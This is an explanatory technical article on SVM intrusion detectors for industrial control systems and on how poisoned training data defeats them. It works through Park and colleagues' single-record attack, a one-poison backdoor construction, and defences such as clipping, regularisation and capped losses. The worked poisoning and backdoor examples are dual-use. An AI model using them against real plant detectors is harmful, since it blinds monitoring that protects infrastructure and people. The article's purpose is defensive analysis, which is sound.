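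The method requires the controllers' source code, a drawback that Inoue and colleagues point out in an earlier version of the work. A plant that bought its control programs from a contractor may not have that code. It would also need a good simulator, since nobody would run faulty code on a working plant.

### A heating system in Cork

Heating and ventilation in buildings now run on networked controllers, so they need detectors too. *Cyber-Physical-Security Framework for Building Energy Management System* (Paridari, El Din Mady and colleagues, 2016) proposes a system that detects false measurements and keeps the heating running despite them. Park and colleagues, who proved the 2017 theorem about a single altered record, cite this framework as a detector trained with an SVM. The 2016 abstract describes the method more generally, as identifying physical correlations between data points, treating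 a value that breaks them as an outlier, and giving the controller an estimate in its place. The team tested the system on a simplified model of a real site.

The SVM appears in the description of the follow-up work, *A Framework for Attack-Resilient Industrial Control Systems*, a journal paper by Paridari, O'Mahony and colleagues (2018). *Resilient Smart Grid Control*, a set of slides by team member Sandberg, identifies the detector as a one-class SVM trained on "healthy data". The case study is the Nimbus microgrid in Cork, Ireland, which has a wind turbine, a battery and a combined heat and power unit. In the heating system, described in Paridari's *Optimal and Resilient Control with Applications in Smart Distribution Grids* (2016), a boiler and the heat and power unit warm the water, a mixing valve regulates the flow to each floor of two buildings, and on/off controllers run the radiators.

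The SVM's features include the raw readings, the differences between those readings and a physical model's predictions, and the mean and standard deviation of values over a recent time window. The mean and standard deviation allow a single record to describe a stretch of time, which the short SWaT windows did poorly.

Sandberg measures how many degrees an attacker can add to a temperature reading without raising an alarm, for a given average time between false alarms, and doesn't report an F1 score. By this measure, the SVM, using raw readings, restricted the attacker more than a detector that relied on the physical model alone. The physical model checks only whether a series of temperatures is possible, while the SVM also reacts to operation that is possible but unusual. This helps because an attacker may know the physics as well as the defender does. In Sandberg's *Physics-Based Attack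 Detection and Countermeasures in Control Systems*, for example, an attacker who controls two actuators on a set of water tanks can coordinate them so that healthy sensors show no sign of the attack.

In the Cork scenario, malware on field devices corrupts two temperature measurements on their way to the local controllers. In the simulation of the 2016 framework, the detector reacts after 1,400 seconds (more than 23 minutes), a delay Sandberg calls the "attacker free time". During this delay, the heating responds to false temperatures. Because a building warms slowly, it can tolerate such a delay better than a pump running dry can.

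### Packets on a control network

Other detectors use the messages between machines instead of physical measurements such as tank levels. In *A novel intrusion detection method based on OCSVM and K-means recursive clustering* (2015), Maglaras and Jiang trained a one-class SVM on network packets. They represented each packet by two numbers, the time since the previous packet and the packet's size, each divided by its maximum. The training data came from a university wireless network and two SCADA testbeds, one small and one medium-sized, both running normally.

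A one-class SVM on network traffic can produce far too many alarms, so Maglaras and Jiang added a second step. A clustering program divides the flagged packets into two groups by score, keeps the group with the more extreme scores, and repeats until the remaining alarms no longer separate. On the small testbed they split 41,000 test packets into four stretches:

| Test packets | What they contain | SVM alarms | Alarms after clustering |
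|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Normal traffic | 129 | 2 |
| 5,000 | Normal traffic, address spoofing, network scan | 658 | 3 |
| 15,000 | Normal traffic, packet flood, network scan | 9,273 | 120 |
| 16,000 | Normal traffic, man-in-the-middle attack | 203 | 3 |

In a man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker relays messages between two devices and can read or alter them. The SVM flagged 1.3% of packets during such an attack and 2.6% when there was no attack. The clustered counts, three alarms and two, are no more informative. Only the flood stands out clearly, and a flood changes the two numbers the detector uses. Maglaras and Jiang concede that the method can miss "more insidious" attacks. They report alarm counts but no missed-attack rate.

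They traced the false alarms in the first stretch to an operator station that sent packets at a different rate in testing than in training. Longer training might have prevented these alarms. On the medium-sized testbed, they had more than three million packets from several days of normal operation. In each batch of 50,000 packets, the plain SVM raised between 40 and 271 alarms, depending on its settings, and clustering reduced them to one or two. That trial contained no attacks, so it measured only false alarms.

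Tonejc, Guettes and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Methods*, applied SVMs to building-automation traffic. They normalised the captured packets, compressed the columns with principal component analysis, and tested a one-class SVM and an SVM classifier alongside clustering and random forests. (A random forest is a large set of decision trees that vote.)

### Rankings with labelled attacks

Müller, Ziras and Heussen (2022), in *Assessment of Cyber-Physical Intrusion Detection and Classification for Industrial Control Systems*, combined network traffic and physical measurements from a water distribution testbed with eight tanks and four PLCs. Another team had recorded the data, which included 20 attacks as well as leaks and breakdowns. For each second, Müller and colleagues summarised the network traffic, about 2,600 packets on average, and joined it to the tank pressures, flows, and pump and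 valve states. After they removed constant columns, each of the 9,185 records had 161 numbers and was labelled normal, denial of service, man-in-the-middle, scanning or physical fault.

Unlike some earlier work, which shuffled the rows, they kept the last two events of each kind entirely for testing. Four classifiers competed, and the team measured the average F1 over the five labels:

| Classifier | Network data only | Network and physical data |
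|---|---|---|
| SVM (RBF kernel) | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Neural network | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.59 | 0.63 |

The SVM clearly performed best once it had the physical data. Müller and colleagues suggest that the neural network had too few records to learn from, and that SVMs cope well with many columns relative to the number of records. Small, labelled data sets like this one suit SVMs best, so the ranking may not hold for larger logs or newer neural networks.

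The average also gives every label the same weight, including scanning, where the SVM's perfect F1 is based on two test records. For man-in-the-middle attacks the SVM scored 0.81, the lowest of the four classifiers, and called 14 of 142 such records normal. It also labelled 86 of 1,546 normal records (5.6%) as an attack or a fault, which at one record a second would produce about 4,800 false alarms a day. Most errors were isolated, so the team used the most common label among the latest six predictions. On the part of the test data where they tried this, average F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.91, and the average delay before detection grew from 0.75 to 3 seconds.

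Two years later Berge and Li, in *Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems aided by Machine Learning*, tried the same combination on a SWaT recording of 3 hours and 45 minutes. They trained SVMs, random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and neural networks, and found that models caught more attack records with both kinds of data than with one. They report the spread of recall across all their models but no separate score for the SVM, so the study doesn't show how it ranks against the others. A 2026 SWaT benchmark by Ozbek and colleagues compares a one-class SVM with other anomaly detectors.

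### Who could have altered the training records

In all of these studies, the researchers controlled how the data was recorded. In a working plant, other people could change the same kind of data, and the access they would need depends on the detector.

The SWaT detectors are vulnerable to changes in the attack log's labels, as well as to spoofed sensors and a rewritten historian. Inoue and colleagues used that log to choose ν and γ, so someone who changed those labels could lead them to choose a worse detector without altering any training records.

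Chen, Poskitt and Sun trained their detector on data from a simulator, so tampering with the historian would not directly affect it. An attacker would need access to the simulator, the controller code or the stored traces. The attacker would gain most by changing the controller code before the team copied it, because the altered program would then produce the "normal" traces that define what the detector accepts.

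In the threat model for the Cork detector, Sandberg assumes that the control centre, the communication network and at least one local controller are trustworthy, and that the attacker can corrupt other local controllers and field devices. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on the European project behind the work, the analytics tool learned the microgrid's behaviour from its many sensors and data sources, so some of the "healthy" training data came from the kind of device that the attacker can corrupt. If the malware had arrived before the recording, the SVM would have learned the false temperatures as healthy ones. The team could look for this before training by comparing the trusted sensor's readings with those of the others.

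Network traffic is the easiest data to contaminate, because anyone who can send packets during the recording can add training records without access to any database. If an attacker sends 500 scanning packets while Maglaras and Jiang's program records 10,000 normal ones, the training set has 10,500 records. With their default ν of 0.01, at most 105 of these can fall outside the boundary, so at least 395 of the scanning packets would count as normal. Maglaras and Jiang list robustness to noisy training samples among the advantages of the one-class SVM, but they report no test of it.

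When training data is labelled, an attacker can change the labels as well as the measurements. Berge and Li marked every second inside a known attack window as malicious and everything else as benign, and they aligned the windows by hand, so a false entry in the attack timeline would relabel a whole block of rows. Müller and colleagues made up for the small number of attacks by interpolating between existing attack records to create synthetic ones, so a normal record falsely labelled as an attack could be used to generate several more. Their SVM also used a C of 10,000, compared with scikit-learn's default of 1, which allows any one of those records to have a very large weight.

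## The proof that one altered record can be enough

Many people and devices can alter a detector's training data, and in the worst case an attacker needs to alter only one record to make a linear two-class SVM fail. Park, Weimer and Lee (2017) proved this in *Resilient Linear Classification* for a family of classifiers that also includes logistic regression. They warn that an intrusion detector trained with an SVM can fail in this way.

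### The attacker's budget and the measure of damage

Park and colleagues call their model of the attacker a bounded feature attack. The attacker can alter up to α⁺ attack records and up to α⁻ normal records, and can replace all the values in each with any numbers. The attacker also knows the training program and every record in the log, and has unlimited computing power.

An attacker may know everything but be able to change very little. Park and colleagues give the example of a hospital whose devices send data to a central store. An intruder who breaks into the store can read all of the data, but can change only the records from devices that have flaws of their own. The same may be true of a plant's historian if many stations can read it but few can write to it.

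The model also covers changed labels. If the attacker overwrites an attack record with the values of a normal one and keeps the label, the training set contains a normal record labelled as an attack.

Park and colleagues measure the damage by training the classifier on the altered training set and testing it on the original set. The score is the larger of the missed-attack rate and the false-alarm rate. A detector that misses 20% of attack records and raises false alarms on 1% of normal ones would score 0.20. The resilience metric V is the highest score the attacker can force, over every possible training set with the given numbers of attack and normal records and every alteration within the budget. V = 1 means that for at least one training set, the attacker can make the detector misclassify every record in one class.

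A detector that never raises an alarm therefore gets the worst possible score, no matter how rare attacks are. A detector that raises an alarm on every record gets the same score, although operators would notice that failure much sooner.

### Proposition 1

Park and colleagues consider only training sets that a linear rule can separate without error before the attack, so any error afterwards is due to the attack. Their Proposition 1 covers linear classifiers trained by minimising the sum of convex losses, without the term ½‖w‖² that favours a wide margin. A convex loss, such as the hinge loss, is a penalty whose graph never bends downwards. For these classifiers, V = 1 whenever α⁺ or α⁻ is at least 1.

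The proof starts from the way such a loss grows. Let t = y h(x), which is positive when the classifier is right about a record, and write the loss as φ(t). Park and colleagues assume that φ(0) = 1 and that φ never increases with t and eventually drops below 1. Because φ is convex, its value halfway between 0 and t is at most the average of its values at the two ends:

φ(t/2) ≤ ½(φ(t) + φ(0))

With φ(0) = 1, this rearranges to

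φ(t) − 1 ≥ 2(φ(t/2) − 1)

On the wrong side of the boundary, doubling a record's distance from it therefore at least doubles the part of the loss above 1, so the loss has no upper limit. With the hinge loss, that part doubles exactly. An attack record with a score of −50 has a loss of 51, and one with a score of −100 has a loss of 101.

Next comes a training set that an attacker can ruin. All attack records have identical values, which put them at a point P, and all normal records sit together at another point Q. The attacker takes one attack record, keeps its label, and moves it along the straight line from P through Q to a point Z far beyond. A linear rule's score changes at a constant rate along a line, so the alarm can switch on or off only once between P and Z. That leaves six possible patterns:

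| At P (other attack records) | At Q (normal records) | At Z (altered record) | Errors on the original records |
|---|---|---|---|
| alarm | silent | silent | none |
| alarm | alarm | alarm | every normal record |
| alarm | alarm | silent | every normal record |
| silent | silent | silent | every attack record |
| silent | silent | alarm | every attack record |
| silent | alarm | alarm | every record |

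Only the pattern in the top row classifies all the original data correctly, and it misclassifies Z. The other five each misclassify at least one whole class. To prove the proposition, we only need to show that the rule with the lowest objective value is not in the top row.

Park and colleagues argue that the attacker can push Z so far out that its loss alone, under any top-row rule, exceeds the total cost of a rule from another row. This argument has a gap, because the loss grows with Z's distance for any one fixed rule, and the top row contains infinitely many rules. Some are nearly flat, with scores close to 0 at P and Q, and can keep the loss at Z near 1 however far away Z is.

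The conclusion still holds with a small change to the argument. When Z is very far away, the only rules in the top row that avoid a large loss are nearly flat. They give almost every record a score near 0, so each record has a loss of about 1, and the total for N records is about N. An equally flat rule tilted the other way still has a loss of about 1 on each record at P and Q, but it gives Z a high positive score and therefore no hinge loss, so its total is about N − 1. This is lower than the total for any rule in the top row, so the rule with the lowest total must misclassify a whole class.

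Statisticians had reached a similar conclusion by a different method. *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine* (Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda, 2014) attributes the SVM's fragility to its unbounded hinge loss. The paper measures robustness by the breakdown point, the largest amount of contamination at which a fitted classifier still carries information about the clean data. It notes from earlier literature that convex losses, including the hinge loss, do not give robust estimators by this measure.

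### Four readings, one of them altered

The four-reading example shows the proof in numbers. The normal readings were 0 and 1, the attack readings were 3 and 4, and the fitted line was h(x) = x − 2. Suppose that an attacker changes the reading 3 to −100 and leaves its label as attack. The table gives the hinge loss of each record under four lines:

| Line | −100 (attack) | 0 (normal) | 1 (normal) | 4 (attack) | Total |
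|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h(x) = x − 2 | 103 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 103 |
| h(x) = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| h(x) = −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| h(x) = −(2x + 99)/101 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 2.06 | 2.08 |

The old line now costs 103. No other line that slopes upwards does well either. For a line h(x) = wx + b, each loss is at least 1 − y h(x), and adding up those four expressions gives

(1 + 100w − b) + (1 + b) + (1 + w + b) + (1 − 4w − b) = 4 + 97w

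Any line that slopes the right way has a positive w, so its total is at least 4. The line in the bottom row of the table slopes slightly downwards, and its total of about 2.08 is the lowest any line can reach. It raises an alarm only for readings below −49.5, so it classifies every reading from 0 to 4 as normal. On the original data it misses both attack readings, so the larger error rate is 1.

Altering a normal record has the opposite effect. If the attacker changes the normal reading 1 to 104, the line that minimizes the training objective classifies every reading from 0 to 4 as an attack.

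Adding the usual ½w² term would not prevent the failure in this example, whatever the value of C. The line fitted to the altered data is almost flat, so the term adds almost nothing to its objective. Rescaling the column doesn't help either, because the same lines are available with the same losses, and the same one still has the lowest loss.

The altered reading doesn't have to be as low as −100. At −2.9, the optimal line, meaning the one that minimises the SVM's objective, is h(x) = 0.5x − 1, which still puts the alarm at 2 and classifies all four original readings correctly. At −3.1, the optimal line slopes downwards and classifies all four as normal. The switch comes at −3 because the two readings labelled attack, −3 and 4, then have the same mean as the two normal readings, 0.5. With one sensor and equal numbers in each class, the optimal line always slopes towards the class with the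 higher mean. This is because the coefficient of w in the sum above is the sum of the normal readings minus the sum of the attack readings, which is 97 when the altered reading is −100. Once the coefficient is positive, any upward slope increases the objective and a slight downward slope reduces it.

The altered record must move the mean of its class past the other class's mean, so its own value must change by more than the gap between the means times the number of records in its class. In the example, the gap is 3 and each class has two records, so the reading has to drop by more than 6, from 3 to below −3. In a log with 50,000 records in each class and a gap of 100 mm between the average tank levels, one reading would have to move by more than 5 km. No level sensor would report such a value, but someone who can edit the historian or the exported file can store it if nothing checks the range.

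### The heartbeat experiment

Park and colleagues tested the proposition on a dataset for detecting irregular heartbeats. Because one of the classifiers they compared was slow to train, they used only a fifth of the training data, 37 positive and 49 negative records, with about 60 of the features. They trained the SVM without the ½‖w‖² term. When trained on unaltered data, the SVM classified all its training records correctly.

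They then altered one record, which they call a point attack. They computed the means of the positive and negative records, drew a ray from the positive mean through the negative mean, and placed the altered record far out on that ray. This is the move from P through Q to Z, with the class means in place of P and Q. The SVM's error score rose from 0 to 1.0, so it misclassified every record of one class.

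The paper's text describes altering a positive record, but its results list one negative record. A second classifier, which counts errors instead of adding up distances, scored 0.027 under the same attack. That is one positive record out of 37, which fits the text better.

The SVM also scored 1.0 when the attacker altered 16 positive and 21 negative records, 43% of the data, by placing them among records of the other class. In this test, a single distant record did as much damage as 37 misplaced ones. The point attack also made the SVM misclassify all the positive records in an experiment on synthetic data, with 20 positive and 80 negative records from two bell-shaped clouds.

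Each of these scores is the error rate for one dataset and one alteration, whereas V is the maximum over all datasets and alterations. Still, the scores show that the proposition isn't limited to the artificial training set in its proof.

### Some training sets or all of them

Proposition 1 guarantees that, for each size, some training set can be ruined. It does not establish whether a particular plant's log is one of them, which is what the plant's engineers want to know.

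In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) look for the smallest number of training labels that an attacker must change in a given dataset before a linear classifier can mislabel one chosen test record. Among several thousand handwritten digits, changing two labels was enough to have a 0 read as a 4. Across 15 public datasets, the average could be as low as 3% of the labels. This attacker needs more changes than the one in the proof, and gets only a single wrong answer, because it can't move any record far away. Finding the exact number for a dataset is NP-complete, so they compute upper and lower bounds.

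For the point attack, part of the answer holds for every training set. Let A be the average score that a linear rule gives the original attack records, and B the average score it gives the normal records. If the altered record lies σ times as far from the attack mean as the normal mean does, in the same direction, its score is A − σ(A − B). Suppose σ is 10,000 and there are 37 attack records. A rule with A − B of only 0.1 gives the altered record a score of about −1,000, which adds about 1,000 to the training loss. A constant score of −1, which never raises an alarm, has a loss of 2 for each attack record, or 74 in total. Training would therefore not produce the rule with the 0.1 difference, and the largest difference it could produce shrinks as σ grows.

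So one record, placed far enough out, always stops a linear SVM from scoring attack records appreciably higher than normal ones on average. But whether the detector still classifies most records correctly depends on how many features it has.

### As many features as records

Suppose that the N training records each have at least N features and are in general position, which here means that no record is a weighted sum of the others. Requiring w·xᵢ = yᵢ for every record then gives N independent linear equations in at least N unknown coefficients, which always have a solution. A solution gives every attack record a score of exactly 1 and every normal record a score of exactly −1, so the total hinge loss is 0.

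This also holds after an attack, as long as the altered record is in general position with the rest. The total loss can be 0 and no loss can be negative, so every fit that minimizes the total loss has a loss of 0 on every record. Such a fit classifies all the unaltered records correctly and can only misclassify the original version of the altered record, which is no longer in the training set. With 37 attack records, the error score is at most 1/37, or 0.027, whereas it can be 1 under Proposition 1.

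This fits with the argument about averages. If the altered record lies on the ray through the two original means, the average score of the attack records still collapses, but only because the missing original receives an enormous negative score. The scores of its 36 neighbours don't change.

An attacker who knows all the data can avoid this outcome by drawing the ray from the mean of the other 36 attack records. The altered record is then a weighted sum of records that are still in the set. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) uses the same fact in a proof, where a new point keeps a set in general position only if it lies outside the spans of the existing points. No linear rule can fit the altered data. A rule that gives positive scores to the 36 attack records and the altered one also gives a positive score to the normal mean, which lies between the mean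 of the 36 and the altered record, and so to at least one normal record.

Even here the detector may not fail completely, because several fits tie for the lowest training objective. One gives all 36 untouched attack records a score of about −1 and misses them all. Another gives 35 of them a score of 1 and the last a score of about −71, with the same objective value of about 72. Park and colleagues' proof requires only that one of the tied fits misclassify a whole class, so this case counts as V = 1. A real training program might return either fit.

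### How far plant logs are from that case

Plant logs have far more records than features. A theorem published by Thomas Cover in 1965 gives the number of ways to label N records in general position that a linear rule can separate. In the form that Häberle and Bölcskei state, it is

C(N, M) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose M−1)]

where M is the number of features, counting the constant b as one more. The four readings have one feature and the constant, so M = 2 and C = 2 × (1 + 3) = 8. Half of the 16 possible labellings are separable. The clean labelling (normal, normal, attack, attack) is one of them. The altered set, read from left to right, is attack, normal, normal, attack, which is not.

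The share of labellings that are separable is exactly half when N = 2M and, for large M, falls steeply as N grows past 2M. With 60 features and the constant, more than 99.9% of the labellings of 86 records are separable, so a random change to one heartbeat record would probably still have allowed an error-free fit. Such a fit would have got at most one original record wrong. The SVM scored 1.0, so either the point attack had ruled out an error-free fit, or the training program failed to find one because one record's values were far larger than the rest.

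Ozbek and colleagues kept 44 SWaT columns. With the constant, these put the halfway point, where half of all labellings are linearly separable, at 90 records, or a minute and a half of data. Among 200 records in general position, fewer than one labelling in a billion would be separable. A log with hundreds of thousands of records has no spare features to absorb a bad one.

Plant sensors are also correlated. Two flow meters on the same pipe show nearly the same number, and a tank's level follows from its inflow and outflow. In *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026), Häberle and Bölcskei point out that general position usually fails when data concentrate on a structure with fewer dimensions than there are columns. They show that the halfway point then depends on the number of dimensions the data span. If 44 columns varied in only ten independent directions, the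 halfway point would be about 20 records instead of 90.

The more records a log holds, the further the altered one has to lie from the rest, as the 5 km tank reading shows. This does give a long log some protection, because a single record is enough only if the attacker can store a value that extreme.

### How much the attacker has to know

The most demanding assumption in the bounded feature attack is that the attacker knows all the data, but some kinds of damage don't require this. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025), Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues prove that adding one record can plant a backdoor in a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss and the ½‖w‖² term. A backdoor is a hidden weakness that has little effect on the classifier's ordinary behaviour until the attacker adds a particular pattern, the trigger, to an input.

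The attacker knows no individual record, but does know the training method, the value of C, the number of records n, a limit R on the length of any record vector, and a limit B on the size of the classifier's scores. The attacker picks a random direction and adds one record in that direction, labelled with the class that the backdoor should produce. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost all others, so the clean records barely counteract the new one. Training then gives the added record a score of at least 1 for its label. Adding B times that record to any input shifts the input's score by at least B, which is enough to overturn the classifier's original decision.

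The added record must have a length greater than

½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

where τ is a limit on how closely any clean record lines up with the chosen direction (the cosine of the angle between them). With 1,000 records, R = 1, C = 1 and τ = 0.1, the length must exceed 100, a hundred times the limit for clean records. As in the point attack, the distance grows with the size of the log. A limit of 0.1 would also be optimistic for a plant. With 44 columns, the cosine between a random direction and a given record is typically about 0.15, and it will be much larger for some of the records in a long log.

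The added record can be much shorter if the attacker finds a direction in which the clean data have no component, such as a column that is 0 in every clean record. Its length then needs to be only 1/√C, or 1 when C = 1. Peinemann and colleagues prove that in this case the classifier gives every clean input the same answer as before, so no test on clean data would reveal the backdoor. Ozbek and colleagues dropped constant columns before training, but this wouldn't remove a column in which a single poisoned record differs from the rest.

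Peinemann and colleagues leave open whether a filter would catch the added record. Their result also differs from Proposition 1 in that the attacker gets the chosen answer only on inputs that contain the trigger, and the classifier otherwise works about as well as before.

### Errors on training records and on new ones

V counts errors on the original training records, while an operator cares about errors on new ones. Park and colleagues argue that a higher V implies more errors on new data, but concede that the difference between a tampered classifier's error on its training records and its error on new ones is not yet characterised.

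When the detector has collapsed, the distinction matters little, because a rule that calls every reading from 0 to 4 normal will do the same with new readings. A low score is harder to interpret, especially when there are more features than records. An SVM can then fit almost any labels perfectly, so a score near 0 is little evidence of how well it will classify new records. Fitting a few wrong labels does not necessarily ruin the classifier, either. *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime* (2020) proves an upper bound on the widest-margin linear classifier's error on new data when features far outnumber records, and the bound covers classifiers that have fitted noisy labels exactly.

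### Detectors that the proposition doesn't cover

Proposition 1 requires two labelled classes and a flat boundary. Its proof moves a record labelled as an attack to the far side of the normal records, but a one-class SVM's training data has no such labels. With an RBF kernel, the loss from a single record is bounded, so the step in which one distant record outweighs all the others fails. The Cork heating detector and the one that Ozbek and colleagues contaminated were both one-class SVMs, so the small losses in the SWaT benchmark don't contradict the proposition.

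## How value limits, regularisation and other losses change the worst case

Proposition 1 assumes that a record can hold any number, that training has no ½‖w‖² regularisation term, and that the loss grows without limit, all of which a plant can change. Value limits and regularisation protect a detector only when used together. A loss that stops growing raises the number of records an attacker needs from one to as many as half a class, but it makes training much harder.

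### Clipping readings to the sensor's range

Suppose that the sensor in the four-reading example can only report values from 0 to 5. A clipping step replaces anything lower with 0 and anything higher with 5, so the attacker's −100 enters training as 0. The record is still wrong, because it puts an attack label on a typical normal reading, but it no longer lies far away from the others. The best fit is

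h(x) = 0.5x − 1

with a total hinge loss of 2.5, of which 2 comes from the altered record. The old line, h(x) = x − 2, would cost 3. The alarm threshold stays at 2, and the detector classifies all four original readings correctly. With C = 1, the attacker could push any one of the four readings to either end of the range, and the threshold would stay between 1.5 and 2.5.

Clipping prevents the reversal here because the slope reverses only when the altered attack reading drops below −3, which the sensor can't report. It also limits the attack on the tank with 50,000 records in each class and a gap of 100 mm between the average levels. Without a limit, one reading had to move by more than 5 km to reverse the slope. If the sensor's range is 0 to 1,000 mm, no reading can move by more than 1,000 mm, so the attacker must alter at least 5,000 records. Altering fewer records can still shift the threshold.

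Clipping doesn't lower V, the worst score over all training sets, because in some training sets the classes lie very close together. Suppose the normal readings are 2.50 and 2.51 and the attack readings are 2.53 and 2.54. This is the four-reading example shrunk by a factor of 100, and without the ½‖w‖² term, shrinking the data doesn't change which records the fit gets right. Changing 2.53 to anything below 2.47 ruins the detector, and clipping allows this because readings just below 2.47 are ordinary for this sensor. Clipping protects a log only if its classes are well separated compared with the sensor's range.

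Park and colleagues suggest clipping as a possible countermeasure to their attack, but they object that the range of a feature is often unknown and that an attacker may alter the data after clipping. The first objection is weaker for a level sensor, whose range is on its data sheet, than for a computed feature such as the standard deviation of a temperature over the last hour. Using the smallest and largest values in the log as limits doesn't help, because one altered record can set a limit. Engineers can address the second objection by clipping inside the training program, immediately before the fit. An attacker who can change data after that point controls the training machine and could replace the detector.

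### How far regularisation lets one record move the boundary

With clipped columns, every record has a limited length. The ½‖w‖² term then limits how much any record can change the detector. To see this, write the objective as an average over the n training records:

F(w) = (λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ)

Here λ sets the regularisation strength. The constant b is now a coefficient in w, multiplying a column that is 1 in every record. Let B be the greatest length of any record, including that column.

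Because of the squared term, a coefficient vector at distance d from the best one has an objective F at least (λ/2)d² higher. Let w be the best vector for the clean log and w′ the best vector for a log in which an attacker has altered k records, and let d be the distance between them. On the clean log, the objective is at least (λ/2)d² higher at w′ than at w, and on the altered log it is at least (λ/2)d² higher at w than at w′. The two differences add up to at least λd².

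In that sum, the regularisation terms cancel, and so do the losses of all the unaltered records. Only the k altered records remain, each once with its old values and once with its new ones. Moving from w to w′ changes the hinge loss of a record by at most Bd, so the sum is at most 2kBd/n. Therefore λd² ≤ 2kBd/n, which gives

‖w − w′‖ ≤ 2kB/(λn)

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, proved the corresponding bound for removing one record. Replacing a record means removing one and adding another, which at most doubles the shift. They wanted to predict a classifier's error on new data and did not consider attackers, but their bound holds for every training set and every record of limited length, including a record chosen to do harm. Their version leaves out b, so b appears above as an extra column.

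With B = 1, λ = 0.01 and n = 50,000, one altered record moves w by at most 0.004. A record's score is the dot product of w and a vector of length at most 1, so no score changes by more than 0.004 either, and every record that scored further than that from zero keeps its classification. With up to 249 altered records, scores change by less than 1, so the detector still correctly classifies every record that had no hinge loss under the clean fit. With 500 altered records, or 1% of the log, scores could shift by as much as 2. A record on the edge of the margin scores only +1 or −1, so the bound no longer guarantees its classification. The detector may still work well, since the bound describes the worst case and most alterations do less.

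A longer log reduces the influence of a fixed number of altered records, but not the influence of a fixed share. If the attacker controls 1% of the records, the bound is 2 whether the log covers a day or a year.

Many SVM programs use C instead of λ. Dividing the earlier objective by Cn gives the one above with λ = 1/(Cn), so the bound becomes 2kBC, which does not depend on the length of the log. For 50,000 records, λ = 0.01 corresponds to C = 0.002. With scikit-learn's default of C = 1, the bound for a single altered record is 2, which is too large to guarantee anything for most records. With the C of 10,000 that Müller and colleagues used, it is 20,000.

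The one-record backdoor of Peinemann and colleagues depends on C in the same way. In a direction that the clean data doesn't use, the poisoned record needs a length of 1 at C = 1 and about 22 at C = 0.002. If clipping limited every record to a length of 1, the attacker would need about 500 copies at C = 0.002.

Strong regularisation also makes the detector less sensitive to real attacks. Setting w to zero gives an objective of 1, so the best w has a regularisation term of at most 1 and a length of at most √(2/λ), which is about 14.1 when λ = 0.01. The 44 SWaT columns of Ozbek and colleagues, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, give records up to 6.7 long once the constant column is included. Dividing every value by 6.7 brings B down to 1. Moving one sensor across its whole range would then change the score by at most 14.1/6.7, or about 2.1, barely enough to go from −1 to +1. Many SWaT attacks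 moved a single reading by much less than its whole range. Bousquet and Elisseeff note more generally that a stable learning program has to accept a significant number of training errors.

The theorem also covers kernels, with B² replaced by the largest value of K(x, x). For the RBF kernel this value is always 1, so the bound holds without clipping. With λ = 0.01 and 50,000 records, altering a single record can't move any score by more than 0.004, even if the record contains a tank level of 5 km. The bound assumes that the column scaling is fixed. If the program computes the scaling from the altered log, one extreme value can still squeeze all the real levels into a narrow range.

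### Losses that stop growing

The truncated hinge loss removes the third assumption by capping the penalty:

min(a, max(0, 1 − y h(x)))

where the cap a is at least 1. *Robust Classification via Support Vector Machines* (2021) credits it to Wu and Liu. With a = 1 it is often called the ramp loss. Once a record's penalty has reached the cap, moving the record further away adds nothing to the objective.

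The four readings are too few to show the benefit, because altering one of two attack records means altering half of the class. Suppose that the sensor also recorded a third attack reading, 5. The attacker again changes the reading 3 to −100, this time without clipping, and C is 1:

| Line | Loss of −100 (attack) | Losses of 0 and 1 (normal) | Losses of 4 and 5 (attack) | Total hinge loss | Total with cap of 1 |
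|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h(x) = (2x − 5)/3 | 69.3 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 69.3 | 1 |
| h(x) = 1 | 0 | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 4 | 2 |

The best fit under the hinge loss is h(x) = 1, which raises an alarm for every reading. Under the capped loss it is h(x) = (2x − 5)/3, which puts the threshold at 2.5. This line misclassifies the altered record, for a loss of 1, but classifies all five original readings correctly. Adding the ½w² term doesn't change the ranking, since it adds only 0.22 to the better line's objective.

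The 0-1 loss counts errors. It is 1 for a misclassified record and 0 for a correctly classified one, however far the record lies from the boundary. In the example, any threshold between 1 and 4 gives one error, and every other rule gives at least two. Some of the tied rules have a threshold above 3, so they miss the altered reading at its original value, but none of them misses the readings 4 and 5.

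Capping the loss stops an attacker from gaining more by placing records farther away, but wrong labels on ordinary records still do damage. Kanamori and colleagues relabelled randomly chosen positive records as negative in the training sets of several classification tasks and measured errors on clean test data. On a spam-filtering task with 1,000 training records and a linear kernel, a standard SVM misclassified 8.3% of messages after training on clean data and 25.6% when relabelled records made up 15% of the training set. With the same share of relabelled records, the error was 24.0% for an SVM with the ramp loss and 20.1% for one that leaves a chosen share of the worst-fitting records out of the objective. All three got much worse because a spam message relabelled as harmless can look like an ordinary message near the boundary.

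### Half of a class

In Park and colleagues' framework, no loss can protect a linear classifier once the attacker controls half of a class. Their Theorem 1 shows that V = 1 if α⁺ is at least half the number of attack records or α⁻ is at least half the number of normal records. The theorem sets the same conditions on the loss as Proposition 1 but doesn't require convexity, so it covers the hinge loss, the truncated hinge loss and the 0-1 loss.

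The proof starts from the same training set as the proof of Proposition 1, with each class at a single point. The attacker moves half or more of the attack records to the far side of the normal records, which then have records labelled attack on both sides. A linear rule can classify only one of these two groups correctly without raising an alarm for the normal records between them. Because the moved group is at least as large as the other, a rule that classifies the moved group correctly has an objective at least as low as one that classifies the other group correctly, and it misses every original attack record. If the attacker can alter exactly half of the attack records, the two rules tie, and under V a tie counts as a failure.

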